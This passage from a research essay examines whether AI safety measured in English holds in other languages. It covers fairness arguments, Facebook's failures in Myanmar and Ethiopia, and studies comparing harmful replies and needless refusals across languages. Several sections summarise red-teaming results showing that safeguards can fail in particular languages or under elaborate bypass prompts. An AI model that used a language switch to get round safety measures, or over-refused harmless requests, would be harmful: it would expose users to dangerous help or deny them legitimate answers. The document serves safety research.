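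Cohere's *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that developers and policymakers must make models safe "for all the language and cultural contexts in which they are deployed". Cohere paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts and label each harm as "global" if people everywhere would recognise it, or "local" if it depends on a particular culture or history. Training a model on the local harms also made it better at avoiding the global ones, so the speakers' knowledge helped other users too. Cohere sells multilingual models and would benefit if customers cared more about multilingual safety. Still, its 2025 paper only asks governments to "encourage" developers to report which languages they cover and how well.

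In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, researchers at Masakhane, a grassroots network working on African languages, say they want communities to take "stewardship" of collecting text that reflects their own values and norms. They don't demand equal testing now. Of more than 2,000 African languages, they classify 15, including Hausa, Swahili and Amharic, as fully ready for safety benchmarks, ten as mostly ready and 33 as emerging. All the others need more basic work first.

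One of their criteria is whether any country where people speak the language has a national AI policy. Only 12 of Africa's 54 countries had one. The criterion makes practical sense because a government with a policy is more likely to fund and oversee the work. But it could also make people wait longer for protection because their government hasn't written a policy, which is the kind of disadvantage that is unfair under the moral argument.

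For some Indigenous communities, the first question is whether they want a company's model to learn their language at all. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the linguist Steven Bird's argument that large language projects often treat a language as an object detached from the people who speak it. On this view, better benchmark scores don't show that a system serves speakers' "needs, agency, and self-determination". In language projects that the UN Development Programme supports in Mexico, Namibia and Serbia, local communities and other local partners decide who owns the data and how to share any revenue.

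Safety testing can conflict with a community's control over its language data, because testers need prompts in the language and those prompts can end up as training data. A community might have to hand over some of its language to get protection from a model it never asked for. Developers could reduce the problem by letting the community keep the prompts and run the tests itself, as Bhatia and colleagues want.

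### Facebook in Myanmar and Ethiopia

Supporters of equal protection can point to Myanmar, where few of Facebook's staff could read Burmese. In 2017, Myanmar's army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya out of the country, after years in which soldiers, officials and nationalist monks had spread hatred of them on Facebook. According to Amnesty International (2022), the company had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar in mid-2014, based in Dublin. One investigation put the number at five in April 2018, for 18 million users. Facebook gave a higher figure, and NDTV reported over 60 "Myanmar language experts" that June. As of Amnesty's report, Facebook had never disclosed how many Burmese-speaking moderators it had during the 2017 killings.

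A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that Facebook's response had been "slow and ineffective", although it had recently improved. The mission itself had reported a post four times because it called a human rights defender a traitor and users had called for his death in the comments. Each time, Facebook replied that the post broke none of its rules. The mission also regretted that Facebook couldn't provide figures on hate speech for individual countries, which were needed to judge its response. Fortune (2018) reported that Facebook had admitted being "too slow".

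No one has established how much violence better moderation would have prevented. According to an independent assessment that Facebook published in 2018, the relationship between posts and offline harm was not fully understood. Amnesty International's *The social atrocity* concluded that the company, now called Meta, "substantially contributed" to the harm. But it put much of the blame on algorithms that promoted hateful posts, and more Burmese-speaking moderators would not have fixed those.

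Three years later, war began in Ethiopia's Tigray region. Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023) reports that a contractor employed about 25 people to moderate posts from Ethiopia, a country of 117 million. They covered three of the country's 85 languages. In 2020, Meta had no classifier to detect hate speech there, even though it had listed Ethiopia as a country at risk. An internal document from 2021 rated the risk of violence as "dire" and the company's capacity to respond as zero out of three. That November, users posted the name, photograph, workplace and home address of Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, and a group of men killed him. By 2023, Meta said it could review posts in four Ethiopian languages.

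Not knowing the languages doesn't excuse Meta, because its own staff had warned of the danger. The company used unpublished information to sort countries into tiers, which determined how much it spent on moderation. Frances Haugen, the former employee who leaked the documents, said Meta usually added a language "under crisis conditions". An AI developer that chooses its test languages privately, and adds one only after something goes wrong, would be doing the same.

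The comparison is limited because Facebook showed posts to millions of people, whereas a chatbot usually answers one person at a time. The two cases are therefore better evidence about propaganda that people might write with a model than about bad medical advice that a model might give.

The cases of the Rohingya and the Tigrayans complicate the idea that developers owe protection only to speakers. Much of the hate speech against the Rohingya was in Burmese, but the Rohingya have their own language. Tigrayans mainly speak Tigrinya, and some of the worst terms for them were Amharic. The people in most danger were often not native speakers of the language that Facebook moderated badly. A developer's duty should therefore extend to anyone its model endangers in a language, whether or not they speak it.

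The same problem arises in choosing who decides what counts as harm. Local knowledge was essential in Ethiopia, where "junta" had come to mean any Tigrayan, a usage no translated list of slurs would include. But according to Victoire Rio, a digital rights researcher whom Amnesty quotes, public opinion in Myanmar in 2017 overwhelmingly supported the army's use of force, so a panel of typical Burmese speakers might have judged many of the posts acceptable. Testers could reduce this risk by including members of the groups under attack on the panel and applying an outside standard. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) uses a United Nations test with six factors, including the political context, the speaker's influence and the likelihood of harm.

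### What human-rights law requires of companies

The human-rights instruments that protect language mostly bind governments.

| Source | What it protects | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 27 | The right of linguistic minorities to use their own language | States that have ratified it |
| UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights | Human rights in general | Sets out a responsibility for companies, but isn't legally binding |
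| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, Article 21 | Freedom from discrimination, including on grounds of language | EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law |
| EU Charter, Article 22 | Linguistic diversity | The same as Article 21 |

Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a poor fit for safety testing. It forbids states to deny members of a linguistic minority the right to use their language with others in their group, and a chatbot that gives bad advice in Tigrinya doesn't stop anyone from speaking it. It also protects only minorities, which leaves out Bengali speakers in Bangladesh. The UN committee that interprets the covenant has said that states must also protect minorities against the acts of private parties. A government could therefore cite Article 27 to support a testing law, but the article places no duty on developers.

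The UN Guiding Principles, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, do address companies. Human Rights Myanmar explains that, under the principles, companies should avoid contributing to harm, look for foreseeable risks, check whether their measures work and take extra care in areas of conflict. The principles also call for consulting the people affected in a way that takes account of language barriers. The UN mission on Myanmar recommended them as a baseline for social media companies in its detailed findings, which appear in Sri Lanka Brief's *OHCHR Myanmar report*. But no court enforces the principles themselves. And under them, a company that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the most severe, which could mean doing far more for some languages than for others.

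The EU Charter is law, but it applies mainly to public bodies. In 2018, the EU's Court of Justice allowed a job applicant to rely on Article 21's ban on religious discrimination against a private employer. A ruling that a company discriminates against Maltese speakers because its model is less safe in Maltese would go much further. The Charter matters more for the AI Office, which has to respect it as part of the European Commission. If the Office tested models only in English, critics could make a stronger case under the Charter against the Office than against any developer.

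### Equal effort, equal failure rates or a minimum floor

"The same protection" could mean that a developer puts equal effort into each language, that its model fails equally often in each, or that no language falls below a minimum standard. These invented figures for three models show how the standards can conflict:

| Model | Spending on safety (English / Amharic) | Harmful answers (English / Amharic) | Standard it meets |
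|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million / $1 million | 1% / 6% | Equal effort |
| B | $1 million / $2 million | 5% / 5% | Equal failure rates |
| C | $1 million / $3 million | 1% / 3% | A floor: at most 3% in any language |

Equal effort is the easiest standard to check, because an auditor can count money and staff. But the same money buys less safety in a language with little data and few experts. Meta had invested heavily in Myanmar by March 2022, when the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight Burmese advertisements containing hate speech taken from the UN mission's reports. Facebook accepted all eight. Human Rights Myanmar later followed 232 hateful posts it found on Facebook between August 2025 and July 2026. It waited a month, reported those that remained and appealed when Facebook rejected its reports. After the appeals, 84 of the 232 posts (36%) were still online. This shows that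 years of extra effort can still leave people badly protected. It doesn't show that Burmese fares worse than English, because the group didn't test English posts.

Requiring equal failure rates comes closest to the demand that systems "work equally well". But this standard would favour model B over model C, even though C is safer for both groups. A developer could also achieve equality by making its model worse in English, which would help nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. Small differences would also be hard to verify. A tester would need more than 750 graded answers in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between failure rates of 1% and 3%.

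The demand for equal failure rates also conflicts with the demand that speakers define harm. To compare rates fairly, a tester has to ask the model equivalent questions in every language. If Telugu speakers write their own questions about local harms, a 4% failure rate in Telugu and a 2% rate in English may reflect different questions. Peppin and colleagues recommend using both translated and locally written tests. Only translated tests can show whether two groups get equal protection, but they are also more likely to miss harms that matter to one of the groups.

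A floor avoids much of this difficulty, because speakers can help write each language's test and the developer has to reach a minimum standard on it. Song and colleagues favour "measurable thresholds" for language support, though their eventual aim is "functional parity". But a company may stop improving once it reaches the floor, leaving Amharic speakers permanently with three times as many harmful answers as English speakers. The fourth step of the argument suggests requiring the floor for severe harms, such as suicide and poisoning, and making the developer publish and justify any gap between languages above it. This is the most defensible version of equal protection, provided the floor also limits needless refusals.

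Many languages can't yet be given even a minimum level of safety testing. Song and colleagues say that most low-resource languages still can't be tested systematically, because a model first has to recognise the script, understand the question and follow instructions. Developers can't owe people a test that nobody knows how to run, but they can owe them a clear admission that it is missing, and perhaps money. Peppin and colleagues call for long-term funding for people who create data in endangered languages.

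Developers can't use this excuse for the 15 African languages that the Masakhane researchers consider fully ready. Anthropic's harmful-request tests cover seven languages, including at most one of those 15, Egyptian Arabic, and only if the Arabic prompts cover that dialect.

If developers owe equal protection to groups of speakers, Irish deserves as much attention as Hausa, but if they owe it to individuals, Hausa comes first because it has tens of millions of speakers. A minimum standard for every language would satisfy both views, but developers would still need some way of weighing languages against each other to decide which to bring up to that standard first.

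### People who speak two languages

Nearly everyone who speaks Irish also speaks English, and can switch to it when the answer matters. Few Chichewa speakers in Malawi can do the same. If the duty is to prevent harm, it is therefore weaker for Irish than for Chichewa, and a company that can afford to test in only one of them should choose Chichewa.

But being able to switch languages protects people only if they know they should. A fluent answer in Irish gives no sign that the model is less safe in Irish, so a developer that relies on people switching should at least warn them. Switching is also harder for a child or for someone in distress. Many people also mix languages such as Hindi and English, but developers design and check safety filters mainly in English, according to *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026). And the other language may have the same problem, as when a Tigrinya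 speaker switches to Amharic, which developers also rarely test.

Some supporters would object to asking people to switch languages even if doing so were completely safe. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) treats the gap between languages as a form of injustice and warns that AI could speed up the shift towards English. That is a serious reason to build good models in Irish, but a weaker reason to spend a limited safety budget on Irish, because testing for dangerous answers does little to prevent the loss of a language.

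### Would companies drop small languages?

A strict moral duty, like a pass mark set in law, could lead a company to stop offering its model in small languages, which would hurt the people the duty was meant to protect. This is another argument for requiring a minimum safety standard in every language rather than equal failure rates.

Basic protection may cost less than companies suggest, though. Cohere's researchers used another model to generate examples of safe refusals, machine-translated them into 101 languages and trained Aya 101, an open model from 2024, on them. Human experts judged that this cut harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 78% to 89%. The training also made the model's answers worse in general, according to the 2024 Cohere paper. But a company that said it couldn't afford any protection in Amharic would have to explain why it couldn't do something similar.

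Supporters can also reply that withdrawal isn't always the worse outcome. Many people in Myanmar regarded Facebook as the whole internet, so losing it would have hurt them badly, but the Rohingya might well have accepted that loss. Whether a flawed model is better than none depends on who gains from it and whom it endangers, and a company should ask both groups before it decides.

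## Whether safety measured in English holds in other languages

How many languages a developer needs to test depends largely on whether a model that behaves safely in English also behaves safely in other languages. If it does, the developer can test a few languages and assume the rest are similar, and who chooses them matters much less. If it doesn't, the developer has to test each language to know how safe the model is in it. Tests of models up to about 2024 mostly found more unsafe answers in other languages than in English. Results for newer models are much more mixed, and some models fail most often in English.

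### Why there might be a gap

One possible cause is safety training, in which developers teach a model to refuse by showing it examples of good and bad replies, mostly in English. The model might learn a general rule against helping people hurt each other, or it might learn something narrower about English sentences. A second possible cause is poor comprehension. A model that reads Javanese poorly may not notice that a request is dangerous. A third is the separate classifiers that screen messages, which may miss dangerous requests in languages they weren't trained on.

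Poor command of a language can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model refuses 60% of dangerous requests in some language, but writes the language so badly that only a tenth of its answers to the rest are usable. It then gives usable help on 4% of the requests. If the next version refuses just as often but is fluent enough that nine in ten of its answers are usable, it gives usable help on 36%. To return to 4%, the developer would have to make the model refuse more than 95% of the requests. The first version was harmless mainly because it wrote the language badly, so a developer that relied on the first test would miss the change.

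Azime and colleagues saw this kind of protection in African languages this year, but it is disappearing as models improve. Claude Fable 5.1's result on the 42-language knowledge test suggests that little of it remains in most of those languages.

### What tests of older models found

*Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 papers published between June 2021 and June 2025. The dominant finding was that models were safer in English. The review also found that small models tuned for one language were often safer than larger multilingual ones, so safety in a language doesn't simply follow from a model's general ability.

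The papers covered 111 languages, but very unevenly. About 90% of the datasets included a language from the best-resourced of the six classes, and fewer than 8% included one from the lowest class, which contains most of the world's languages. Many researchers machine-translated English prompts, and 26 of 42 evaluations used only automated grading. The review is therefore good evidence of a gap between English and other fairly large languages in older models, but weak evidence about small languages.

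Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LinguaSafe*, tried to avoid relying on translation by building a test of 45,000 items in 12 languages that combines translated prompts, prompts adapted to local culture, and material that native speakers had written online. They gave it to nine models from 2024 and early 2025. Their "vulnerability score", where lower is better, averages the results of a multiple-choice test on recognising harmful content and the rate of unsafe replies.

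| Model | English | Chinese | Thai | Korean | Hungarian | Bengali | Malay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.0 | 23.5 | 5.9 | 20.1 | 28.3 | 24.0 | 26.6 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 | 27.6 | 18.6 | 28.2 | 30.5 | 24.5 | 19.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 31.0 | 34.3 | 47.0 | 33.0 |

Ning and colleagues write that most models did significantly better in English, but English had the best score for only four of the nine models. The amount of text available in a language was also a poor predictor of its score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse in Chinese (23.5) than in Serbian (7.9), which has far less text online. A developer that tested English, Chinese and Thai could not have predicted the Hungarian result.

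These scores have two weaknesses as a measure of danger. Unsafe replies were fairly rare, so much of each score reflects the multiple-choice test. And because some of the material was native to each language, the models weren't answering the same questions in Thai as in Hungarian.

Claude did better in Thai and Arabic than in English, but it was also more likely to treat harmless prompts in those languages as harmful. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compared two older open models in English and 11 other languages. Outside English, one refused too few harmful prompts. The other refused harmful prompts about equally often in every language, but it refused 6.4% of harmless prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. Someone who counted only harmful answers would have concluded that the second model's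 safety in English held in the other languages.

### Models that fail most in English

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test, reported in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*. They used 315 English prompts from an existing set, with versions in Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 models from five companies, most of them at four levels of randomness, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each language, producing 1.9 million replies. GPT-5.2 graded the replies, and two human evaluators agreed with its grades on 93% and 97% of a sample of 300.

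| Model family | Harmful replies, all languages | Configurations that did worst in English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% | 0 of 24 |
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% | 0 of 12 |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |

GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would predict. Grok, by contrast, gave harmful replies more often in English (22.0% of prompts) than in Javanese (15.4%), Swahili (14.7%) or Bengali (12.3%). English was the least safe language overall, partly because Grok accounted for more than a quarter of the configurations and had the highest failure rates.

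Grok's results in Javanese don't seem to come from a failure to understand the prompts. Zhang and colleagues had another model flag replies that showed a failure to understand the language. It flagged about 4% of Grok's replies in Javanese and under 2% in Swahili, and leaving those out changed each harmful-reply rate by less than one percentage point. The check would have missed replies in which Grok understood the request but gave useless instructions, so it doesn't show how much usable help people would have got.

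Prompts written by English speakers may also work best in English. Ning and colleagues doubt this explanation because they found the same pattern with a second set of prompts, on which 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English. But they describe both sets as translations of English benchmarks, so the second test doesn't rule it out. Most of the models tested were small, fast versions such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which may behave differently from their developers' flagship models.

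Zhang and colleagues then borrowed a method from exam design to separate the reasons for failure. In their formula, the probability that a model replies safely to a prompt is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*[(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)]</sup>)

Here *θ* is how safe the model is in English, and *δ* is how much that changes in another language. The prompt's difficulty in English is *β*, *γ* is the difficulty that the other language adds to every prompt, and *τ* is the further difficulty it adds to this particular prompt. The number *a* measures how well the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. For example, if *a* is 1 and the model's safety exceeds the prompt's difficulty by 2, the model replies safely 88% of the time. If *τ* adds 1 to the difficulty in Swahili, that falls to 73%.

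Because *τ* is not always close to zero, a developer can't rely on trying a few prompts in a new language, seeing how far the results shift, and adjusting all its English results by that amount. Of the prompts that the researchers compared, 44% were harder in Javanese than in English, as were 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. The biggest differences were more often on physical harms such as theft and weapons than on subjects such as discrimination. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ*.

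The formula still worked fairly well for languages missing from its data. When the researchers left out all the data for one language and then compared a safe reply with an unsafe one in that language, the formula gave the safe reply the higher probability about 87.5% of the time. Results in some languages can therefore help predict which models and prompts will cause trouble in another. But this measures only how well the formula ranks replies, and a formula that ranks them correctly could still be wrong about whether a model fails on 3% or 15% of prompts in Javanese.

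In low-resource languages, models also more often refused a prompt on one attempt and answered it on another. A single run, like the one the national institutes used in their ten-language exercise, is therefore least reliable in these languages, which also have the least other evidence.

### How far safety training carries over

These tests show how finished models behave, but their developers don't publish which languages they used in safety training. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, controlled the training themselves. They started with two sizes of Llama 3.1 from which other people had removed the trained refusals, and taught the models to refuse again using examples in different sets of languages. They then tested them with 1,400 harmful prompts in each of 12 European languages. For the larger model, with 70 billion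 parameters, the percentages of harmful replies were:

| Languages of the training examples | Number of examples | English | Slovenian | Slovak | Latvian | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new training | 0 | 81.1 | 73.3 | 72.1 | 57.3 | 67.9 |
| English only | 2,889 | 0.1 | 19.8 | 13.5 | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| English and five other large languages | 17,334 | 0.4 | 11.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 2.9 |
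| All except English | 31,779 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Training in English alone removed more than 90% of the harmful replies on average, and nearly three-quarters of those in Slovenian. But the model still answered one in five harmful prompts in Slovenian, even though a test in English would have shown almost no harmful replies.

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training isn't enough. The table supports that conclusion but doesn't fully establish that the lack of other languages is the cause, because the model trained on all 12 languages was also trained on 12 times as many examples. The transfer between languages may also look stronger than it would in a new model if traces of Meta's original safety training survived the removal of the refusals.

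The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, gave slightly fewer harmful replies after English-only training (2.5% on average) than after training in all 12 languages (3.5%), although the paper's text says the opposite. But English-only training also made the model much less likely to reply in the language of the question. In German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, the share of replies in the right language fell by nearly 40%. Refusing in English prevents misuse as well as refusing in Slovak does, but it gives little help to a Slovak speaker in distress.

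English was also a better language to train in than a small language. The smaller model gave harmful replies to 6% of the Latvian prompts after training only in English, but to 35% of the English prompts after training only in Latvian. Related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish, tended to give similar results. A developer could therefore choose test languages from different families, but a good result in Polish would be only moderate evidence that the model is safe in Slovak.

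Researchers have also looked inside models to learn why refusals transfer between languages. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a single pattern of internal activity largely controls refusals and is shared across languages. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) reports that languages also share some of the artificial neurons involved in safety. Training a model to treat translated requests like their English originals activated dormant safe behaviour in other languages. In *All Languages Matter* (2023), an early ten-language test, changing only the prompt also made ChatGPT safer outside English.

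*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) argues against a safety system shared across languages. It finds that prompts in low-resource languages connect only weakly to the internal patterns behind safety in English, but describes this evidence as correlational. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) studied three open models in 23 languages and argues that the models recognise harm in low-resource languages but fail to act on it.

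If models can detect harm in every language they can process, a single correction to their refusals might protect speakers of languages the developer never tested. Otherwise, the developer needs examples from each language, or at least each language family. The three models in the 23-language study had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, so the disagreement may not apply to the models most people use.

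### Classifiers and other judges

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro*, evaluated seven frontier models, two of which only make images. The other five took a "multilingual safety" test in 18 languages, on which GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 77.5%. The researchers asked the models to act as moderators and judge whether other people's prompts, and the replies to them, were unsafe. The results are therefore better evidence of how well the models classify unsafe content than of how safely they answer prompts themselves.

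The 77.5% is an average of four F1 scores. An F1 score combines the share of unsafe items a judge flags with the share of flagged items that are actually unsafe, and a perfect judge gets 1. On a standard set of prompts covering general harms, GPT-5.2 scored between 0.84 and 0.88 in all 17 languages, and the other four models were nearly as consistent. On prompts based on the AI rules of particular countries, GPT-5.2 ranged from 0.74 in Japanese to 0.91 in Arabic and Portuguese, and Doubao 1.8 ranged from 0.20 in Hindi to 0.45 in Chinese. Because the rules also differ between countries, some of this variation may reflect harder rules rather than language.

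This is encouraging for obvious harms in widely spoken languages. But none of the 18 languages was low-resource, and the classifiers that developers run on every message are often much smaller than these models. If a small classifier can handle fewer languages than the model it protects, the risk will be greatest in the languages that only the model can handle.

Ma and colleagues found that under one type of attack, 97% of Grok 4.1 Fast's replies were safe in English, but only 3% were safe in Chinese. Zhang and colleagues had found Grok least safe in English, but mostly with short, direct requests. So the language in which a model is least safe can depend on how someone asks.

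### Is the gap closing?

The gap seems to be shrinking in widely spoken languages. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests in nine combinations of English, Spanish and Chinese. The gap also seems to be smaller in larger models. In the European experiment, the original Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave harmful replies to 0.6% of the English prompts and 34.6% of the Latvian ones. The version with 70 billion parameters gave harmful replies to 3.3% and 5.6%.

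Needless refusals have fallen too, at least in medicine. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o, from 2024, declined to answer 2.0% of the questions in Zulu, 1.5% in Swahili and none in English. GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash declined none. But an answer isn't necessarily safe, and someone who asks about a drug dose in Zulu may be worse off with a confident wrong answer than with a refusal.

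Other recent results are less encouraging. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten leading models in 12 Indic languages, using 6,000 prompts on subjects such as caste, religion and health, and found only 12.8% agreement across languages. This figure may overstate the inconsistency. If it counts only prompts that got the same verdict in all 12 languages, then languages that each gave the usual verdict 84% of the time would produce about that result (0.84<sup>12</sup> is 0.12). A 16% chance of an unusual verdict in each language would still be a serious problem. Azime and colleagues found that models refused unsafe prompts less often in most of ten African languages than in English translation. Refusal rates rose when the researchers switched to their own grader, so part of the gap may come from the grading.

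Newer models aren't always safer. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the safest Gemini configuration used Gemini 2.0 Flash and the least safe used the newer Gemini 3 Flash. The safest Claude configuration used Claude 3 Haiku and the least safe used its successor, Haiku 4.5. Nobody has published a test of several generations of flagship models on the same prompts in low-resource languages, so it is unknown whether flagship models are becoming safer in those languages.

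### Dangerous help in Korean

Most of this research tests for everyday harms, sometimes along with a few questions about weapons and terrorism. Zhang and colleagues found that models which refuse one kind of harm tend to refuse others, which is some reason to think that tests of everyday harms are informative about severe misuse. But developers often add extra safeguards against weapons and cyberattacks, and these tests don't show whether those safeguards work in other languages.

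The best public comparison for severe misuse covers only English and Korean. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a project of the company Scale AI and Korea's AI Safety Institute, tested 14 models on 1,235 tasks. Of these, 389 concerned chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and the rest concerned political violence, serious crime and leaks of sensitive information. Native Korean speakers translated the prompts. For 670 tasks that mentioned particular places or institutions, they also made versions set in South Korea instead of the United States, to separate the effect of language from that of setting.

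The researchers scored each reply from 0 to 100 for the amount and severity of its harmful content. Scores averaged about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, although the researchers had expected the Korean versions to produce more dangerous answers. For the weapons tasks, the drop was 7.9 points. Moving the setting to South Korea lowered scores by about another 4 points.

The prompts in this test were elaborate attempts to bypass safeguards, and their writers had refined them on leading American models, so they may have been less effective in translation. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with plain requests, to which the models gave harmful help 9.6% of the time on average. The five leading closed models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, helped less often in Korean than in English, by an average of 4.5 percentage points. But five open models, including DeepSeek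 V3.2 and Llama 4, helped more often in Korean, by 6.0 points. Testing only in English would have somewhat overestimated the danger of the closed models and underestimated that of the open ones, which anyone can download and their developers can't recall.

The models appeared safer in Korean partly because they were more cautious in general. Some refused up to about twice as many harmless requests in Korean as in English. But when they did answer the elaborate prompts, 12 of the 14 models also gave less harmful answers in Korean.

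Korean is so well resourced that these results are weak evidence of what would happen in Hausa or Lao, which have no comparable public test.

### What would settle the question

A convincing test of harm to speakers would use current flagship models as people use them, with their classifiers and standing instructions. Researchers would choose perhaps 30 languages at random from all those the model can write, and native speakers would write the questions and grade the answers. Before the test, the developer would use results from the languages it usually tests to predict the rates of harmful answers and needless refusals in each new one. If the predictions were within one or two percentage points in all 30, testing a few languages would be enough for most purposes. If they were badly wrong in several, the developer would have to test every language it offers.

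Good results in 30 randomly chosen languages would also make it unlikely that the model is unsafe in many others. If it were unsafe in a tenth of its languages, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them only about 4% of the time (0.9<sup>30</sup>).

That result would be fairly reassuring about harm to speakers but not about misuse. If the model can write in 200 languages, more than a dozen could still be unsafe, and an attacker needs only one. Finding one language in which the complete system gave much more dangerous help than in English would prove that English tests aren't enough, but no number of good results could prove that they are, since there would always be another language or mixture of languages to try.

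Developers could still come close to an answer by finding out how their safeguards work. If a frontier model's refusals depend on the meaning of a request, regardless of language, then the model can refuse in any language it understands well enough to give dangerous help. The developer would also have to show that its classifiers catch dangerous requests in every language in which the model can answer them.

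## Whether translation and automated grading can replace native speakers

A convincing test in 30 languages would need speakers of each one to write the questions and grade the answers. If translation software could supply the questions and a model could grade the answers, a developer could test 100 languages with little more effort than one. Many researchers already work this way. But translation and grading fail in different ways, and a developer can automate one without the other.

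### How much testing relies on translation

Uppadhyay and colleagues at Microsoft Research India divided the 51 multilingual benchmarks in their survey into 242 datasets covering 219 languages. They counted each language in each dataset separately. Of these, 56% were translated from English, 36% originated in the language itself, and 8% were partly adapted. The benchmarks with the most languages relied most heavily on translation.

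Eighty-two of the languages had only one benchmark each, so nobody could check its results against another's. Safety tests made up 7% to 9% of the material in the two best-resourced classes of language and 1% in the two least-resourced. The team checked 23 recent model releases, and only four included safety results in more than one language: two Claude models and two Cohere models.

Translated tests can also give inflated scores. Earlier studies cited in the survey found that models scored higher on a test's translations if they had seen the English version during training. A model trained to refuse a well-known set of English prompts might therefore do well on the Hausa translation and still mishandle the questions Hausa speakers actually ask.

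### What translation does to a harmful prompt

Translated text often keeps the word order and idioms of the original, a pattern linguists call translationese. Someone asking about an overdose in their own language wouldn't write that way. A stiff, formal prompt might make a model more cautious than it would be with a real user, or it might hide the person's distress, so a translated test could overstate or understate the model's safety.

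Translation can also change a prompt's meaning. In *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), human reviewers checked 100 machine-translated harmful prompts per language and agreed with about 97% of the translations. Even a 3% error rate matters when failures are rare. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 harmful prompts become harmless in translation and the model answers them all. If it also answers 1% of the other 970, it answers about 40. With a grader that only separates answers from refusals, the measured failure rate would be 4%, four times the true rate.

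Some prompts no longer work as tests even when they are translated accurately. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a tester who asked a model for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, with a suitable name for each. The model called the gambler Kok Wei, the drunk Siva and the drug user Razif. Singaporeans would recognise these as Chinese, Indian and Malay names, and the tester objected that the model had matched each ethnic group to a stereotypical vice. If a translator put the prompt into Japanese and made the prisoners Japanese, their names would not reveal this stereotyping. If the prisoners stayed Singaporean, a Japanese grader would probably miss the problem.

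Other harms have no English counterpart to translate. Thai participants in the same exercise listed "Kalaland", literally "coconut shell land", an insult aimed at Thais considered narrow-minded. *Marking benchmarks* (2026), an article in the Indian Institute of Technology Madras magazine Shaastra, describes scams that exploit India's instant-payment system and one-time passwords. An American fraud test would be unlikely to include a request for someone's details from Aadhaar, India's national identity system.

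Tests built for a particular place seem to measure more of what people there care about. According to *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025), scores on localised tests correlated at 0.68 with local people's judgements of the models, compared with 0.47 for translated tests. Most of those benchmarks measure ability, so the difference could be larger or smaller for safety tests.

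Translation is much less of a problem when testing for misuse. Someone who seeks dangerous help in a language they don't speak will use translation software to write the prompt and read the reply. Machine-translated prompts are therefore a realistic test of that risk, though not of the risk from an attacker who speaks the language.

Developers can also ask models to check translations, with mixed results. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, measured how often AI agents agreed to fetch a web page for a harmful request. The rate was 27.5 percentage points higher in Igbo than in English. The difference was still 23.3 points when the researchers kept only the translations that passed their strictest check, so bad translation could explain only a small part of it. But in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*,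 a model asked whether prompts had kept their original intent rejected 24 English prompts about copyright that nobody had changed.

### Automated graders compared with native speakers

Recent comparisons between automated graders and people are fairly encouraging for widely spoken languages. Besides Nawal and colleagues, three projects report these comparisons by language: *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), *BabelSafe* (2026) and the South Asian test by Pattnayak and Chowdhuri. Some of the results are given as kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

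| Source | What people and the machine judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nawal and colleagues | How harmful an answer is, from 1 to 5 | English 85%, Chinese 81%, Hindi 78% |
| *Who Pays More for Safety?* | Which of two answers is better | Kappa: English 0.66, Chinese 0.65, Korean 0.63 |
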